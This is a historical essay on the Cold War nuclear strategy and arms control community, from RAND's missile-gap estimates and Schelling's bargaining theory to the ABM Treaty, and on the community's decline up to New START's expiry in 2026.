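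RAND's analysts knew less about Soviet missile forces than they thought. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its national estimates to contractors, so RAND received only the Air Force's figures, which from 1959 were higher than those of the other agencies. The analysts followed good practice by repeating their calculations with different assumptions, but this guards against error only if the range of assumptions includes the true value. Having read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles, they thought it cautious to assume an attack with 150 or 250, and they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

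Ellsberg thought RAND had misjudged Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. Its work had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to disarm the United States with missiles and would build it as soon as they could. In passages quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, he writes that they had passed up their only chance to do so, between 1959 and 1962.

### The build-up that followed

The Air Force quickly put the Gaither report to use. In February 1958, its *ICBM Force Objectives* listed the panel's recommendation of 600 ICBMs first among the considerations behind its own force goals. Kaplan shows that the Air Force was selective about the advice it took. It agreed that many bombers would be destroyed on the ground, since this was a reason to buy more of them. It also kept more bombers in the air, which pleased pilots and wore out old aircraft sooner. But it consistently resisted building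 hardened shelters, which would have protected the bombers it already had.

Eisenhower resisted the larger programmes. He had asked an aide what had happened to the missing Soviet bombers, and the answer made him doubt the claims about Soviet missiles. He could not explain his doubts in public without revealing American spy flights. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, and Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar that reached the White House. McNamara later said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread scarce data without meaning to mislead anyone.

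The discovery did not stop the American programme. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, wrote to Kennedy that the first Minuteman missiles were the start of a three-year build-up to 800 (Zuckert 1962). He also described efforts to ready them for the Cuban crisis. The Minuteman force stopped at 1,000, alongside 41 missile submarines. A later estimate published by the State Department put Soviet ICBM launchers at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

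In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) defended planning against the "worst plausible case", but conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The mistaken forecast of a missile gap better explains why the programme began on such a scale than why it continued, because Kennedy's advisers had the corrected numbers before they settled the size of the Minuteman force. By then the services expected the missiles, and a president who had campaigned on the gap would have found it awkward to cancel them.

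American estimators later made the opposite error and underestimated the Soviet buildup. In 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised the forecast of Soviet launchers for 1968 from at most 582 to between 600 and 700. By then the Soviet Union was building quickly, perhaps partly because it had been so far behind.

### Counterforce and the demand for missiles

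William Kaufmann's proposal that American forces attack Soviet weapons first and hold back from cities was humane in intent, since it would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. McNamara adopted the idea, and in June 1962 he told an audience at the University of Michigan that the aim in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population" (McNamara 1962, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*).

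Kaufmann's strategy of attacking Soviet missiles set no obvious upper limit on the number of weapons needed. McNamara calculated in 1967 that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. That number stays the same however many missiles the Soviet Union builds, but the number needed to attack the missiles rises with each one built. If planners aim two warheads at each launcher, 25 launchers require 50 warheads and 1,000 launchers require 2,000. A government that sees its missiles becoming targets is also likely to build more of them.

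The services already wanted far more than McNamara did. In 1961 the Air Force proposed buying 600 Minutemen in silos in a single year's budget, the Joint Chiefs proposed 300, and McNamara proposed 100. LeMay (1961), the Air Force's chief of staff, replied in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that McNamara claimed to reject "minimum deterrence", the idea that a small force is enough, but was proposing something close to it. According to Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, the Air Force then used McNamara's counterforce strategy to argue for more Minutemen, a new bomber and an air-launched missile. Strategic forces already took a third of a $45 billion defence budget.

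Counterforce also works best against missiles that are still on their launchers, so it gives planners a reason to think about attacking first. In July 1961 military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on a possible surprise attack on the Soviet Union. The American Prospect (1994), which first published the record, reports that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected American superiority to make a successful first strike possible in late 1963. The record shows that the side with the real lead in missiles was studying how to use it. It does not prove that anyone recommended an attack, because military staffs study many options they do not intend to carry out.

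McNamara moved to "assured destruction", which gave him a point at which he could stop adding weapons, although military plans still included strikes against Soviet forces. Kaufmann could not prevent the Air Force from quoting him, but he had developed the doctrine of targeting those forces at an institute the Air Force funded. Any strategist there could have foreseen how the Air Force would use a doctrine that made every new Soviet weapon a reason to build an American one.

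### Bombing as a form of bargaining

The belief that governments can influence an enemy by adjusting punishment came to nuclear strategy from criminal law. In an extract from his book *Strange Stability*, Wilson traces "deterrence" to nineteenth-century criminologists, who used it to mean preventing crime through fear of punishment. Lawyers in the American government brought the term into nuclear policy in the early 1950s. In 1954 Kaufmann proposed to "fit the punishment to the crime", answering each level of aggression in kind. Some criminologists had always doubted that offenders weigh costs and benefits calmly.

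Schelling developed the idea furthest, treating the power to hurt as bargaining power. In his account, a government inflicts some pain, keeps more in reserve, and offers to stop if the enemy complies. In August 1964 the United States accused North Vietnam of attacking its ships in the Tonkin Gulf and responded with air strikes, which Schelling compared in *Arms and Influence* to a good piece of repartee.

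John McNaughton, the friend Schelling had sent to the Pentagon in his place, had to apply this thinking to Vietnam. In May 1964 McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that McNaughton's group was planning air strikes that would hurt North Vietnam without destroying it, so that its leaders would stop supporting the war in the South. Kaplan writes that McNaughton asked Schelling to help him find something that the United States could demand Hanoi stop doing, that Hanoi would actually stop, that the Americans could soon see had stopped, and that Hanoi could not simply resume after the bombing. They talked for more than an hour and found nothing. Schelling advised that any campaign should last no more than about three weeks, because if it had not worked by then it never would.

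The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March 1965. Three weeks later McNaughton wrote that the situation in South Vietnam was bad and deteriorating. Johnson continued the bombing, with pauses, until November 1968. American aircraft dropped more than 600,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam, which kept sending men and supplies south. A five-day pause in May 1965 and a 37-day pause the following winter brought no concessions. By August 1966 the JASON scientists were reporting that the bombing had no measurable effect on the war in the South.

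Schelling did not design Rolling Thunder, and Johnson had his own reason for bombing gradually, a fear that a heavier attack might bring China into the war. Several generals blamed the campaign's failure on this restraint, but North Vietnam needed few supplies to keep fighting, and its allies replaced what it lost. The theory failed mainly because Hanoi's leaders were fighting to unify their country and accepted far more suffering than American planners expected. When Schelling could not think of a workable demand, McNaughton had good reason to doubt that Schelling's theory applied, but he went on planning the bombing.

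When officials applied the theory against a real opponent in Vietnam, they could see within months that it was failing. Nobody could check nuclear strategists' calculations against a nuclear war, so a strategist could be wrong about Soviet behaviour for a whole career.

### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) extends the criticism from particular mistakes to the whole community. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that the arms controllers represented the weapons business, including some very successful contractors, and that its interests shaped their arguments about stability. The usual account presents them as independent scientists who restrained that business. Wilson calls them "R&D elites" because, in his view, they always argued for more research and development. An admiring 2025 review of the book in Publishers Weekly adds that their technical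 criticisms of the government also made a case for funding their own research. One of them told a student protester in 1974 that finding ways to kill people was not necessarily bad for society.

The Gaither panel fits this description. Sprague's company made electronic components, Foster was an executive at the Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation, and Robert Prim, another member of the steering committee, worked at Bell Laboratories. Bell had designed the Nike-Hercules, one of two missiles the panel recommended for defending bomber bases. Because of these ties, few panel members had reason to ask whether the country needed fewer weapons, though the ties do not show that anyone acted in bad faith.

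Wilson is also right that "stability" was a flexible word. Schelling used it against a nationwide missile defence, and in 1967 General Wheeler used it in favour of one. It could justify expensive new weapons, such as missile submarines, as contributions to peace. Scientists also preferred developing weapons to deploying them. In missile defence, for example, they opposed building Nike Zeus while research continued on its successor. That habit was risky because once engineers had a working design, few officials wanted to give it up, as happened with MIRVs.

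Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021), in *Casting the atomic canon*, make a similar complaint about the study of nuclear strategy as a whole. They argue that historians too often treat the strategists' classic texts as impartial contributions to knowledge and neglect the interests behind them. They call the nuclear experts' record of prediction "at best questionable" and think the field has underrated luck as a reason no nuclear war happened. They also cite a finding from the standard history of the subject, by Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, that strategists on both sides were preoccupied with an attack out of the blue that neither government appears to have seriously considered.

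Wilson's thesis is less convincing about the positions that individual experts took. Bethe, Wiesner and other members of PSAC worked for years for a complete test ban, which would have directly restricted the weapons laboratories. Arms controllers also tried to stop MIRV flight tests, which are a stage of development. So "always" is too strong. Experts with similar ties to the weapons business also gave different advice. Bethe and Teller both worked with the weapons laboratories and took opposite sides on testing, and in 1967 all four men who had served as presidential science adviser opposed a missile defence that would have brought contractors $20 billion. The experts' interests may better explain why so few of them took disarmament seriously, although it was also difficult to verify.

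### What the experts corrected

Scientific advisers also helped provide the evidence that ended belief in the missile gap. James Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, had persuaded Eisenhower to build the U-2 spy plane, and they backed the Corona satellite programme that he approved in February 1958. Bird and Bird note that the first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The Gaither panel itself had urged the government to collect better intelligence, even if this meant taking risks.

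Some members of the panel changed their minds. In 1957 Wiesner endorsed a recommendation for a defence against ICBMs "at the earliest possible date". Four years later he opposed Nike Zeus, and by 1964 he was telling the public that no such defence would work. Ellsberg contributed to an October 1961 speech in which a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, let Moscow know that Washington had seen through its bluff. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that this correction humiliated Khrushchev just after he had eased his demands over Berlin, and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

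The experts were wrong about Soviet numbers, but their advice on protecting weapons was still sound. American bombers were easy to destroy in 1957, as Sprague's figures indicated. Silos, submarines and alerts made later forces much harder to destroy, although the alerts created a risk of accidents.

Military planners working without civilian critics would probably have built more weapons. In the late 1950s, the bomber command's intelligence officers claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If any number of missiles might be hidden, the command could always ask for more weapons to hit them and more to replace its own losses. Former RAND analysts in McNamara's office supplied many of the arguments against a larger Minuteman force.

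In 1960 the intelligence staffs of the Army and Navy, rather than the civilians at RAND, came closest to the truth about Soviet missiles. Most officials dismissed their dissent because both services competed with the Air Force for money. Their forecast of 50 missiles by mid-1961 was still at least double the number that satellites found.

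## How far the experts explain the agreements

Experts might deserve most of the credit for the agreements that limited Soviet missiles, even though they had earlier been badly wrong about how many there were. Emanuel Adler made the best-known case for this in *The emergence of cooperation*. He was arguing against structural realists, who explain change in world politics mainly by shifts in power among states. Adler thought ideas mattered too, especially in arms control, because leaders' expectations about nuclear war came partly from theories and models produced by a fairly small group of experts.

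### Adler's argument

Adler describes the spread of arms control as a kind of evolution, an approach he took partly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Several ideas compete, experts develop one of them into a new theory, politicians select it, it spreads to the other country, and both governments change their behavior as a result.

The competition is easy to document, because by 1960 American officials were hearing from advocates of superiority, arms controllers, disarmers and supporters of world government. The innovation is also well documented. Leaders knew without theorists' help that nuclear war would be a disaster, and Adler quotes Eisenhower saying "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The experts added the much less obvious claim that Americans would be safer if Soviet missiles were safe from attack. Most senior officers found this odd, since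 it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces. Knopf distinguishes learning what nuclear weapons do from inferring what policy should follow. People who agreed about the destruction have drawn different conclusions from it, favoring abolition, stability or superiority, so the arms controllers' conclusion probably needed advocates.

American politicians took up the theory in stages. Kennedy hired several of the people who had developed it, and he declined to build Nike Zeus. In 1968 Halperin helped write it into the American negotiating position. The record under Nixon is mixed. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), before the mid-1970s only Americans who accepted that both countries should stay vulnerable described their aims in SALT as strategic stability. They included Gerard Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers. Melvin Laird did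 not use the term. Nixon privately doubted the idea and left the term out of his speeches on SALT, though he borrowed the arms controllers' language about reducing fear when he presented the agreements to Congress.

The evidence is weakest for the spread of the theory to Moscow. Soviet scientists and officials had heard the argument by the end of 1967, but there is little evidence that it persuaded their leaders. In recollections that Nazarkin includes, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev says the two governments did not even share an understanding of the agenda when SALT began. The political scientist Eric Grynaviski, whose work is summarised in George Washington University's *Constructive Illusions* (2014), argues that the two countries cooperated between 1972 and 1979 because they wrongly believed they understood each other, and that a real understanding would have made cooperation less likely.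 If he is right, Soviet signatures on the agreements are poor evidence that Soviet leaders had accepted American ideas.

Neither government built a nationwide missile defence while the ABM Treaty lasted, which was one important change in behaviour. But both kept building accurate missiles with several warheads, which were just as objectionable under the theory. From 1974, American officials who wanted to keep a technical lead also began to talk about stability. *Negotiating Primacy* shows that they meant the danger from large Soviet missiles and said little about the growing ability of American weapons to destroy Soviet silos. American politicians adopted more of the arms controllers' vocabulary than of their policies.

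### Two powers protecting their position

Cameron offers the main rival account. He thinks the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain why the negotiations began or how they went. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep their dominance of world politics, and they used arms control to contain developments that threatened it and might have led to war. Hedley Bull, who wrote one of the three standard books on arms control in 1961, said much the same in the 1970s.

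One of these developments was the possibility of a West German bomb. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, attributes Soviet pressure on Berlin largely to fear of such a bomb. The 1963 test ban made it much harder for signatories without nuclear weapons to develop them. American and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. This helps explain why two governments that could not agree on inspections settled so quickly for a treaty that did little to slow their own weapons design. McNamara told the Senate that the ban might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

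Cameron's account is strongest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had alarmed both superpowers. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, traces the treaty to an understanding the superpowers reached between 1964 and 1966, which kept NATO's nuclear arrangements as they were and denied West Germany a nuclear force of its own. The theory of stability had little to do with this bargain. CNA also describes officials on both sides as learning to cooperate by experiment, which would have left outside experts with less to teach them.

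Cameron explains SALT mainly through domestic politics. Nixon wanted a missile defence partly as a bargaining chip, but he nearly lost the funding for it because of the revolt against the Vietnam War. By late 1970 he had no progress to show in Vietnam or with China, so he sped up the arms talks because he needed a breakthrough somewhere. In its summary of Cameron's book *The Double Game*, Carnegie Endowment (2018) says Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with public opinion.

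Nixon also had to reassure allies. A few weeks before he signed the SALT agreements, he said that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. His administration therefore pressed on with multiple warheads (MIRVs) and planned a new missile, a new submarine and a new bomber. From Adler's account, one would expect the arms controllers to have stopped MIRVs first.

Cameron is better at explaining why the two governments wanted agreements than why they agreed on these particular limits. Two powers anxious about new nuclear states had a good reason to keep a thin missile defence, since Johnson's government had justified Sentinel as protection against China. They instead gave up all nationwide defences, including thin ones. A shared interest in dominance was no reason to do this, but the American arms controllers had a theory that recommended it. Senators who disliked Safeguard did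 not need a treaty to stop it either, because they could have refused to fund it.

### Parity, satellites, cost, protest and Cuba

The growth of the Soviet arsenal explains Moscow's timing better than the spread of American ideas. Soviet leaders rejected a ban on missile defences while they were far behind in offensive missiles and negotiated seriously once they had caught up. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Cameron quotes, thinks they wanted to turn their new strength into diplomatic prestige. But the Soviet buildup doesn't explain the first agreements, which were signed in 1963, when the United States was far ahead. It also doesn't explain why the two countries limited missile defences, since equal powers could as easily have limited only offensive weapons.

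Satellites let each side check compliance without inspectors, so the dispute over inspectors that had sunk the full test ban did not sink SALT. The Interim Agreement limited launchers and not warheads because satellites could count only the launchers. Satellites made agreement possible, but they did not make either government want one, since American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for nine years before the talks opened. The experts deserve some of the credit for the satellites, because Killian and Edwin Land had backed the first satellite programme.

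Cost gave both governments a reason to doubt missile defence. When an American proposed to Ambassador Dobrynin in 1964 that both countries renounce it, he estimated that a major system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Nazarkin. But a government that only wanted to save money could have cancelled its own system, and both governments spent heavily on offensive missiles. A government needs a treaty if it is worried about the other side's system, and that worry was central to the arms controllers' argument.

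Public protest explains why testing came first on the agenda. The strategists were mainly concerned with surprise attack and would probably not have chosen that order. Knopf found that protesters had little say over a treaty's terms but could help it through the Senate. In the 1980s, the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals never won a freeze, but it pushed the Reagan administration into talks earlier than it had intended. Knopf may understate the protesters' influence on the terms of the 1963 treaty, because it removed most of the fallout, which had worried the public, and left the weapons alone. Adler himself credits the peace movement with helping to set disarmament aside and make room for arms control.

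The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the 1963 agreements. In Cameron's account, the failure in Cuba convinced Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course, and no American seminar could have done that. The crisis explains much less about SALT, which began seven years after it under different leaders in both countries.

### The atomic scientists of the 1940s

Physicists tried to influence nuclear policy before an arms control community existed. They had prestige and access to leaders, but they mostly failed.

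In 1944 Niels Bohr met with Roosevelt and Churchill to urge them to approach Moscow before the bomb was finished. According to *The atomic bomb* (2017), the meeting with Churchill went so badly that Churchill eventually said Bohr should be detained as a security risk. Roosevelt had been friendlier, but that September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, failed more often. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* recounts how in 1939 he wrote a letter about the bomb for Albert Einstein to sign, and had a friend of President Roosevelt's deliver it. Roosevelt set up a committee, which authorised $6,000 for research and did little else. The programme did not grow quickly until two years later, after Vannevar Bush took an official British report to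 the president.

In 1945 Szilard wanted to stop the use of the bomb on Japan and to give scientists a say in what happened afterwards. He got an appointment at the White House through old associates of Truman in Kansas City. Truman would not see him and referred him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

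In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. They argue that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough. In a review of their study, Langosco (2022) accepts only a weaker claim, that people who want influence must understand the institutions they work with.

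The later arms controllers are evidence for the weaker version. Kaysen, Wiesner and Halperin did not make the final decisions on missile defence or the test ban, but they had offices, allies in other agencies and several years to make their case, and presidents sometimes took their advice. Szilard also did better after the war, once he began to organise. Palladium credits his campaign with helping to put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control, and he helped found the Pugwash conferences. Burja and Lerangis could fairly reply that the experts still lost when the person in charge wanted something else. In 1971, for example, Kissinger settled the outline of SALT without telling Gerard Smith, who led the delegation.

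Vannevar Bush is an awkward case for both sides of this argument. He understood Washington very well. By his own account he needed less than ten minutes with Roosevelt to get approval for a new wartime research organisation, which he staffed with colleagues. He also favoured international control of atomic energy, which the American and Soviet governments never agreed on. His position did not help, because Moscow was determined to have its own bomb and Washington would not give up its bombs first. By 1963 both countries had large arsenals and had just come close to war. The arms controllers were better organised than the atomic scientists, but they also worked in much more favourable circumstances, and it is unknown how either group would have done in the other's place.

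### Causing, shaping and hastening

The claim that the experts caused the agreements has the least support. Concern about fallout, fear of a German bomb and the Cuban missile crisis would probably have led to some limit on testing even without a theory of stability. Once the arsenals were roughly equal and the Vietnam War had turned Congress against new weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably also have agreed to some limit on missiles.

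The claim that the experts shaped the terms is much better supported, at least for the ABM Treaty. The arms controllers' theory explains why Americans had proposed the ban in 1964, when the United States was ahead in offensive missiles and had the better technology. Moscow may have signed mainly to stop a technically better American system, but that does not explain the American proposal. The arms controllers still needed allies who did not share their theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have each served disarmers, believers in stability and seekers of military advantage, partly because these groups expected to benefit at different times.

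The experts had much less influence on the Interim Agreement. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Schelling himself recognised that freezing launchers while warheads multiplied made the balance less stable. The scientists affected the terms of the test ban mainly by failing to agree on how to tell earthquakes from underground tests, which left a partial ban as the only treaty available.

The evidence that the experts sped up agreement is good for the hotline and test ban of 1963 but poor for the missile defence treaty of 1972. The 1963 agreements both came within a year of the missile crisis, and negotiators could start from proposals written before it. The 1972 treaty came eight years after Ruina's proposal, and the size of the Soviet arsenal, the war in Vietnam and the invasion of Czechoslovakia affected the timing more than any shortage of ideas did. The early meetings may have saved time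 by letting Soviet scientists raise objections before the official talks, but historians have too few Soviet documents to tell.

All of this rests on one community, which scholars have studied largely because agreements followed its work. Its members worked for years for a complete test ban and against MIRVs and failed at both, so their record is mixed even when they were most influential. A better test would compare them with other groups of experts and with other agreements. The atomic scientists had expertise but won no agreement with Moscow, and the superpowers reached the Non-Proliferation Treaty with little help from the theory of stability. These two comparisons are too few to show how often a community like this one makes a difference.

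## How long it took to build the community, and how it declined

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty 26 years after the Army Air Forces set up Project RAND and 12 years after the summer study in Cambridge where Schelling, Wiesner and others worked out much of the reasoning behind the treaty. Any estimate of how long the arms controllers needed therefore depends on the starting event and the result chosen.

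### The intervals

The table gives intervals to the nearest year. "Shared theory" means the *Daedalus* issue of autumn 1960 and Schelling and Halperin's book of early 1961.

| Starting point | Shared theory, 1960–61 | Members in office, January 1961 | Test ban, August 1963 | ABM Treaty, May 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, March 1946 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 26 |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
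| Geneva talks, second half of 1958 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Summer study, 1960 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 3 | 12 |

Meaningful estimates of how long it took to build the community range from about 3 to 26 years. Shorter estimates are not very informative, because by 1960 the participants already had most of their ideas and only needed to write them down and wait for an election.

Even the longest count leaves out several years of wartime preparation, when Wiesner and Rabi worked on radar at MIT and Bethe and Kistiakowsky worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. When Eisenhower and Killian needed scientists in the 1950s, they could call on people who had run secret projects and knew the generals personally. The government had funded that work to win the war. Without the experience it gave these scientists, RAND and PSAC would probably have taken longer to become useful.

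### Two spans of fifteen years

In a 1985 essay, which *Foreign Affairs* reprinted in *A New Cold War?* (2018), Schelling called the fifteen years from 1957 to 1972 a story of "intellectual achievement transformed into policy". The period began with the Gaither panel's alarm about American bombers and ended with the ABM Treaty. Wallsten's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly fifteen years, but for the time RAND and researchers close to it took to produce the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. He dates RAND from its independence in 1948, so his period would end in about 1963.

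Schelling measured the time from an alarm to a treaty, and Wallsten measured the time from the founding of an institute to a set of concepts. The two periods overlap by about six years and together span 24 years, so using either figure as the time from founding an institute to signing a treaty underestimates it by about ten years.

The start and end dates of both periods are uncertain. Schelling's starting date leaves out the bomber base study of 1951 to 1954, which already contained the calculations that alarmed people in 1957. Wallsten's list of concepts includes the escalation ladder, a ranking of the steps by which a conflict might grow, and Herman Kahn published his book on the idea in 1965. Wallsten also concedes that nobody can know whether the same concepts would have appeared without RAND.

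### What set the pace

Inventing the concepts took little time once officials needed them. In autumn 1960 Schelling wrote that thinking on arms control had changed widely "in the last year or so", and he credited much of this to official attention to surprise attack. He recalled in 1985 that the agreement to hold the Geneva talks forced the American government to work out what it thought, and that the whole Western team settled on a common view after a few weeks of discussion in Washington.

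Progress was slow from 1946 to 1957, when the Air Force paid for most of the research on nuclear strategy and wanted to know how to fight and win. A foundation could have paid a few economists and physicists to ask how the United States and the Soviet Union might limit their weapons. They could hardly have produced a theory of arms control in 1948, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, but by 1954 Wohlstetter's team had the necessary figures and the Soviet stockpile was growing. Funding this work might have produced the theory three or four years sooner.

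Training was also quick, at least for people who arrived with other skills. Schelling had administered American aid to Europe for several years and taught economics at Yale before he first visited RAND in 1957, and he was a leading authority by 1960. Halperin started with much less experience. Krepon (2019) describes how Schelling met him while giving a talk at Yale, brought him to Harvard and introduced him to Kissinger. Halperin was still very young when his book with Schelling appeared in 1961. He entered the Pentagon in 1966, and by 1968 he was drafting the American position for SALT. So a beginner with an excellent teacher needed seven or eight years to reach work that affected a treaty. More fellowships would have trained more people like Halperin, but would not have trained each of them much faster.

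Research funding could not have produced a receptive president. Eisenhower listened to scientists after Sputnik, but the strategists did not get government posts until after the 1960 election, and they still had to wait once in office. According to Cameron, by mid-1961 Kennedy was increasingly considering a bargain in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would give up any nuclear ambitions. But he was unwilling to confront the West Germans over it until the Cuban missile crisis had changed the Soviet position.

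The longest wait was for Soviet parity, from Ruina's proposal of January 1964 to the end of the decade. Research grants could not have shortened it, but a smaller American force might have, because the Soviet Union would have had fewer missiles to match. In 1961 Kennedy's White House advisers wanted fewer Minuteman missiles than McNamara did. If they had won, parity might have come a year or two sooner, though Soviet leaders might also have built more slowly. The Vietnam War and the invasion of Czechoslovakia then added delays unrelated to missiles.

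Money could have helped most in seismology, which had little American funding before 1959. If the Vela programme had begun five years earlier, both delegations would have had better estimates of how many earthquakes looked like bombs. The 1958 agreement might then not have collapsed when new data arrived, though the delegations would still have disagreed about inspectors.

Some results did not have to wait for Soviet agreement. Schelling pointed out that the United States made its own forces less vulnerable in the early 1960s by putting Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles in submarines, "without any boost from arms control". That took about five years from the Gaither report. The Navy had begun Polaris before the report, so the experts deserve only part of the credit.

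### How many people, at what cost

About sixty people took part in the *Daedalus* conference of May 1960. PSAC had eighteen original members and JASON began with about twenty, and some people belonged to more than one of these groups. RAND had roughly 430 researchers in the early 1960s, most of whom did not work on nuclear strategy. If one in ten did, the core community had at most about 140 members. The few hundred people usually counted in the wider community include officials, occasional authors and those who joined later.

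RAND's budget gives a rough idea of what the community cost. In 1962 RAND spent a little over $20 million, or about $47,000 per researcher, including support staff and buildings. At that rate, 140 people working full time would have cost about $6.5 million a year, but most of them were professors who gave the subject only part of their time. If forty people at RAND worked on it full time and the other hundred for a third of the year, the cost falls to about $3.4 million. Prices have risen about elevenfold since then, so the two estimates are roughly $37 million and $72 million a year in 2026 money.

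These figures are guesses, and a different assumption about RAND would change them considerably. But they show how little the experts' thinking cost compared with almost everything around it. At 1961 prices, the whole community cost about as much each year as one Minuteman missile. The $18 million a year that the Berkner panel recommended for seismology was at least two and a half times as much. The estimate excludes the secret intelligence and engineering data that the experts drew on, which cost far more than their salaries and which no private foundation could have bought.

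### Forgetting the question

In his 1985 essay, Schelling dated the decline from the ABM Treaty, which he called the end point of successful arms control. He wrote that American efforts since then had lacked any coherent theory of what they were for. Negotiators had turned to counting weapons in fixed categories, such as land-based and submarine missiles.

He contrasted this with a paper that Glenn Kent, an Air Force colonel, had published through Harvard's Center for International Affairs in 1963. Kent asked what the two countries should limit if they could limit only one thing, and proposed the total area that each country's warheads could destroy. The area a warhead can destroy grows with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield, so a one-megaton warhead counts as 1 and a warhead of an eighth of a megaton counts as ¼. Under a fixed limit, a country could replace 100 large single-warhead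 missiles with 400 small ones. It could destroy no more than before, but an enemy would have to hit 400 targets instead of 100. Kent also worked out that a missile's volume would be roughly proportional to the area its warheads could destroy, so each side could check the other by looking at its missiles from a distance.

Schelling admitted that the formula had aged, but he thought Kent's question still deserved more attention than it got. He argued that because the question was neglected, the SALT categories had led the United States to buy the MX, a large missile with ten warheads in a fixed silo. The MX threatened Soviet missiles and was an easy target for them, and he thought submarines would have been a better purchase.

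Krepon revisited this essay in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He agreed with Schelling about weapons built to destroy other weapons, but he blamed the laboratories, military services and missile manufacturers that decision makers listened to. He noted that Schelling's pessimism was badly timed, because in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev surprised almost everyone by agreeing to eliminate a whole class of shorter-range and intermediate-range missiles. He also defended counting, because outsiders can use the numbers to judge whether the nuclear powers are becoming more or less dangerous.

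Governments still agreed to reduce their arsenals in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after arms control theory had lost its influence. START II applied the theory by banning MIRVed land-based missiles, but the ban never took effect. The officials who negotiated these treaties had gained their experience during SALT and its successors, when talks were nearly always under way.

### After the Soviet Union

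When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, governments and foundations lost their most pressing reason to pay for the work. The last American nuclear test took place in September 1992, so a weapon designer who was 30 then is now 64. Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the State Department absorbed its staff in 1999. According to Wallsten's summary of a history by Jean-Loup Samaan, RAND's old model weakened between 1989 and 2009 because of how federal money arrived, the movement of staff in and out of government, and looser ties with universities. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy research, announced that it would leave the field. Schelling died in 2016, and by 2021 most of the others who met in Cambridge in 1960 had also died.

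Complacency contributed to the decline. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history by a veteran of the field for AFSA, the American diplomats' association, describes successes followed by lulls. One cause is the belief that governments with treaties in place need only carry them out. New thinking then slows or stops, and so does the practice that trains the next negotiators.

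The last such success was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Officials who joined either government after 2010 have never seen a new treaty on strategic weapons concluded. The gap since New START was signed is already longer than the time from Sputnik to the ABM Treaty. It is better evidence of lost experience than of reduced headcount, since many people still study nuclear weapons but few have negotiated limits on them or inspected a missile base.

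### Without a treaty

Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The six months passed without progress. In early August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had turned down a Russian offer to keep the main limits temporarily, because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that no dialogue was taking place.

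Russian officials blame the United States for this. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster, quotes Russia's representative at the United Nations in Geneva as saying Washington has confirmed it is ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Russia itself had stopped taking part in the treaty three years before it expired.

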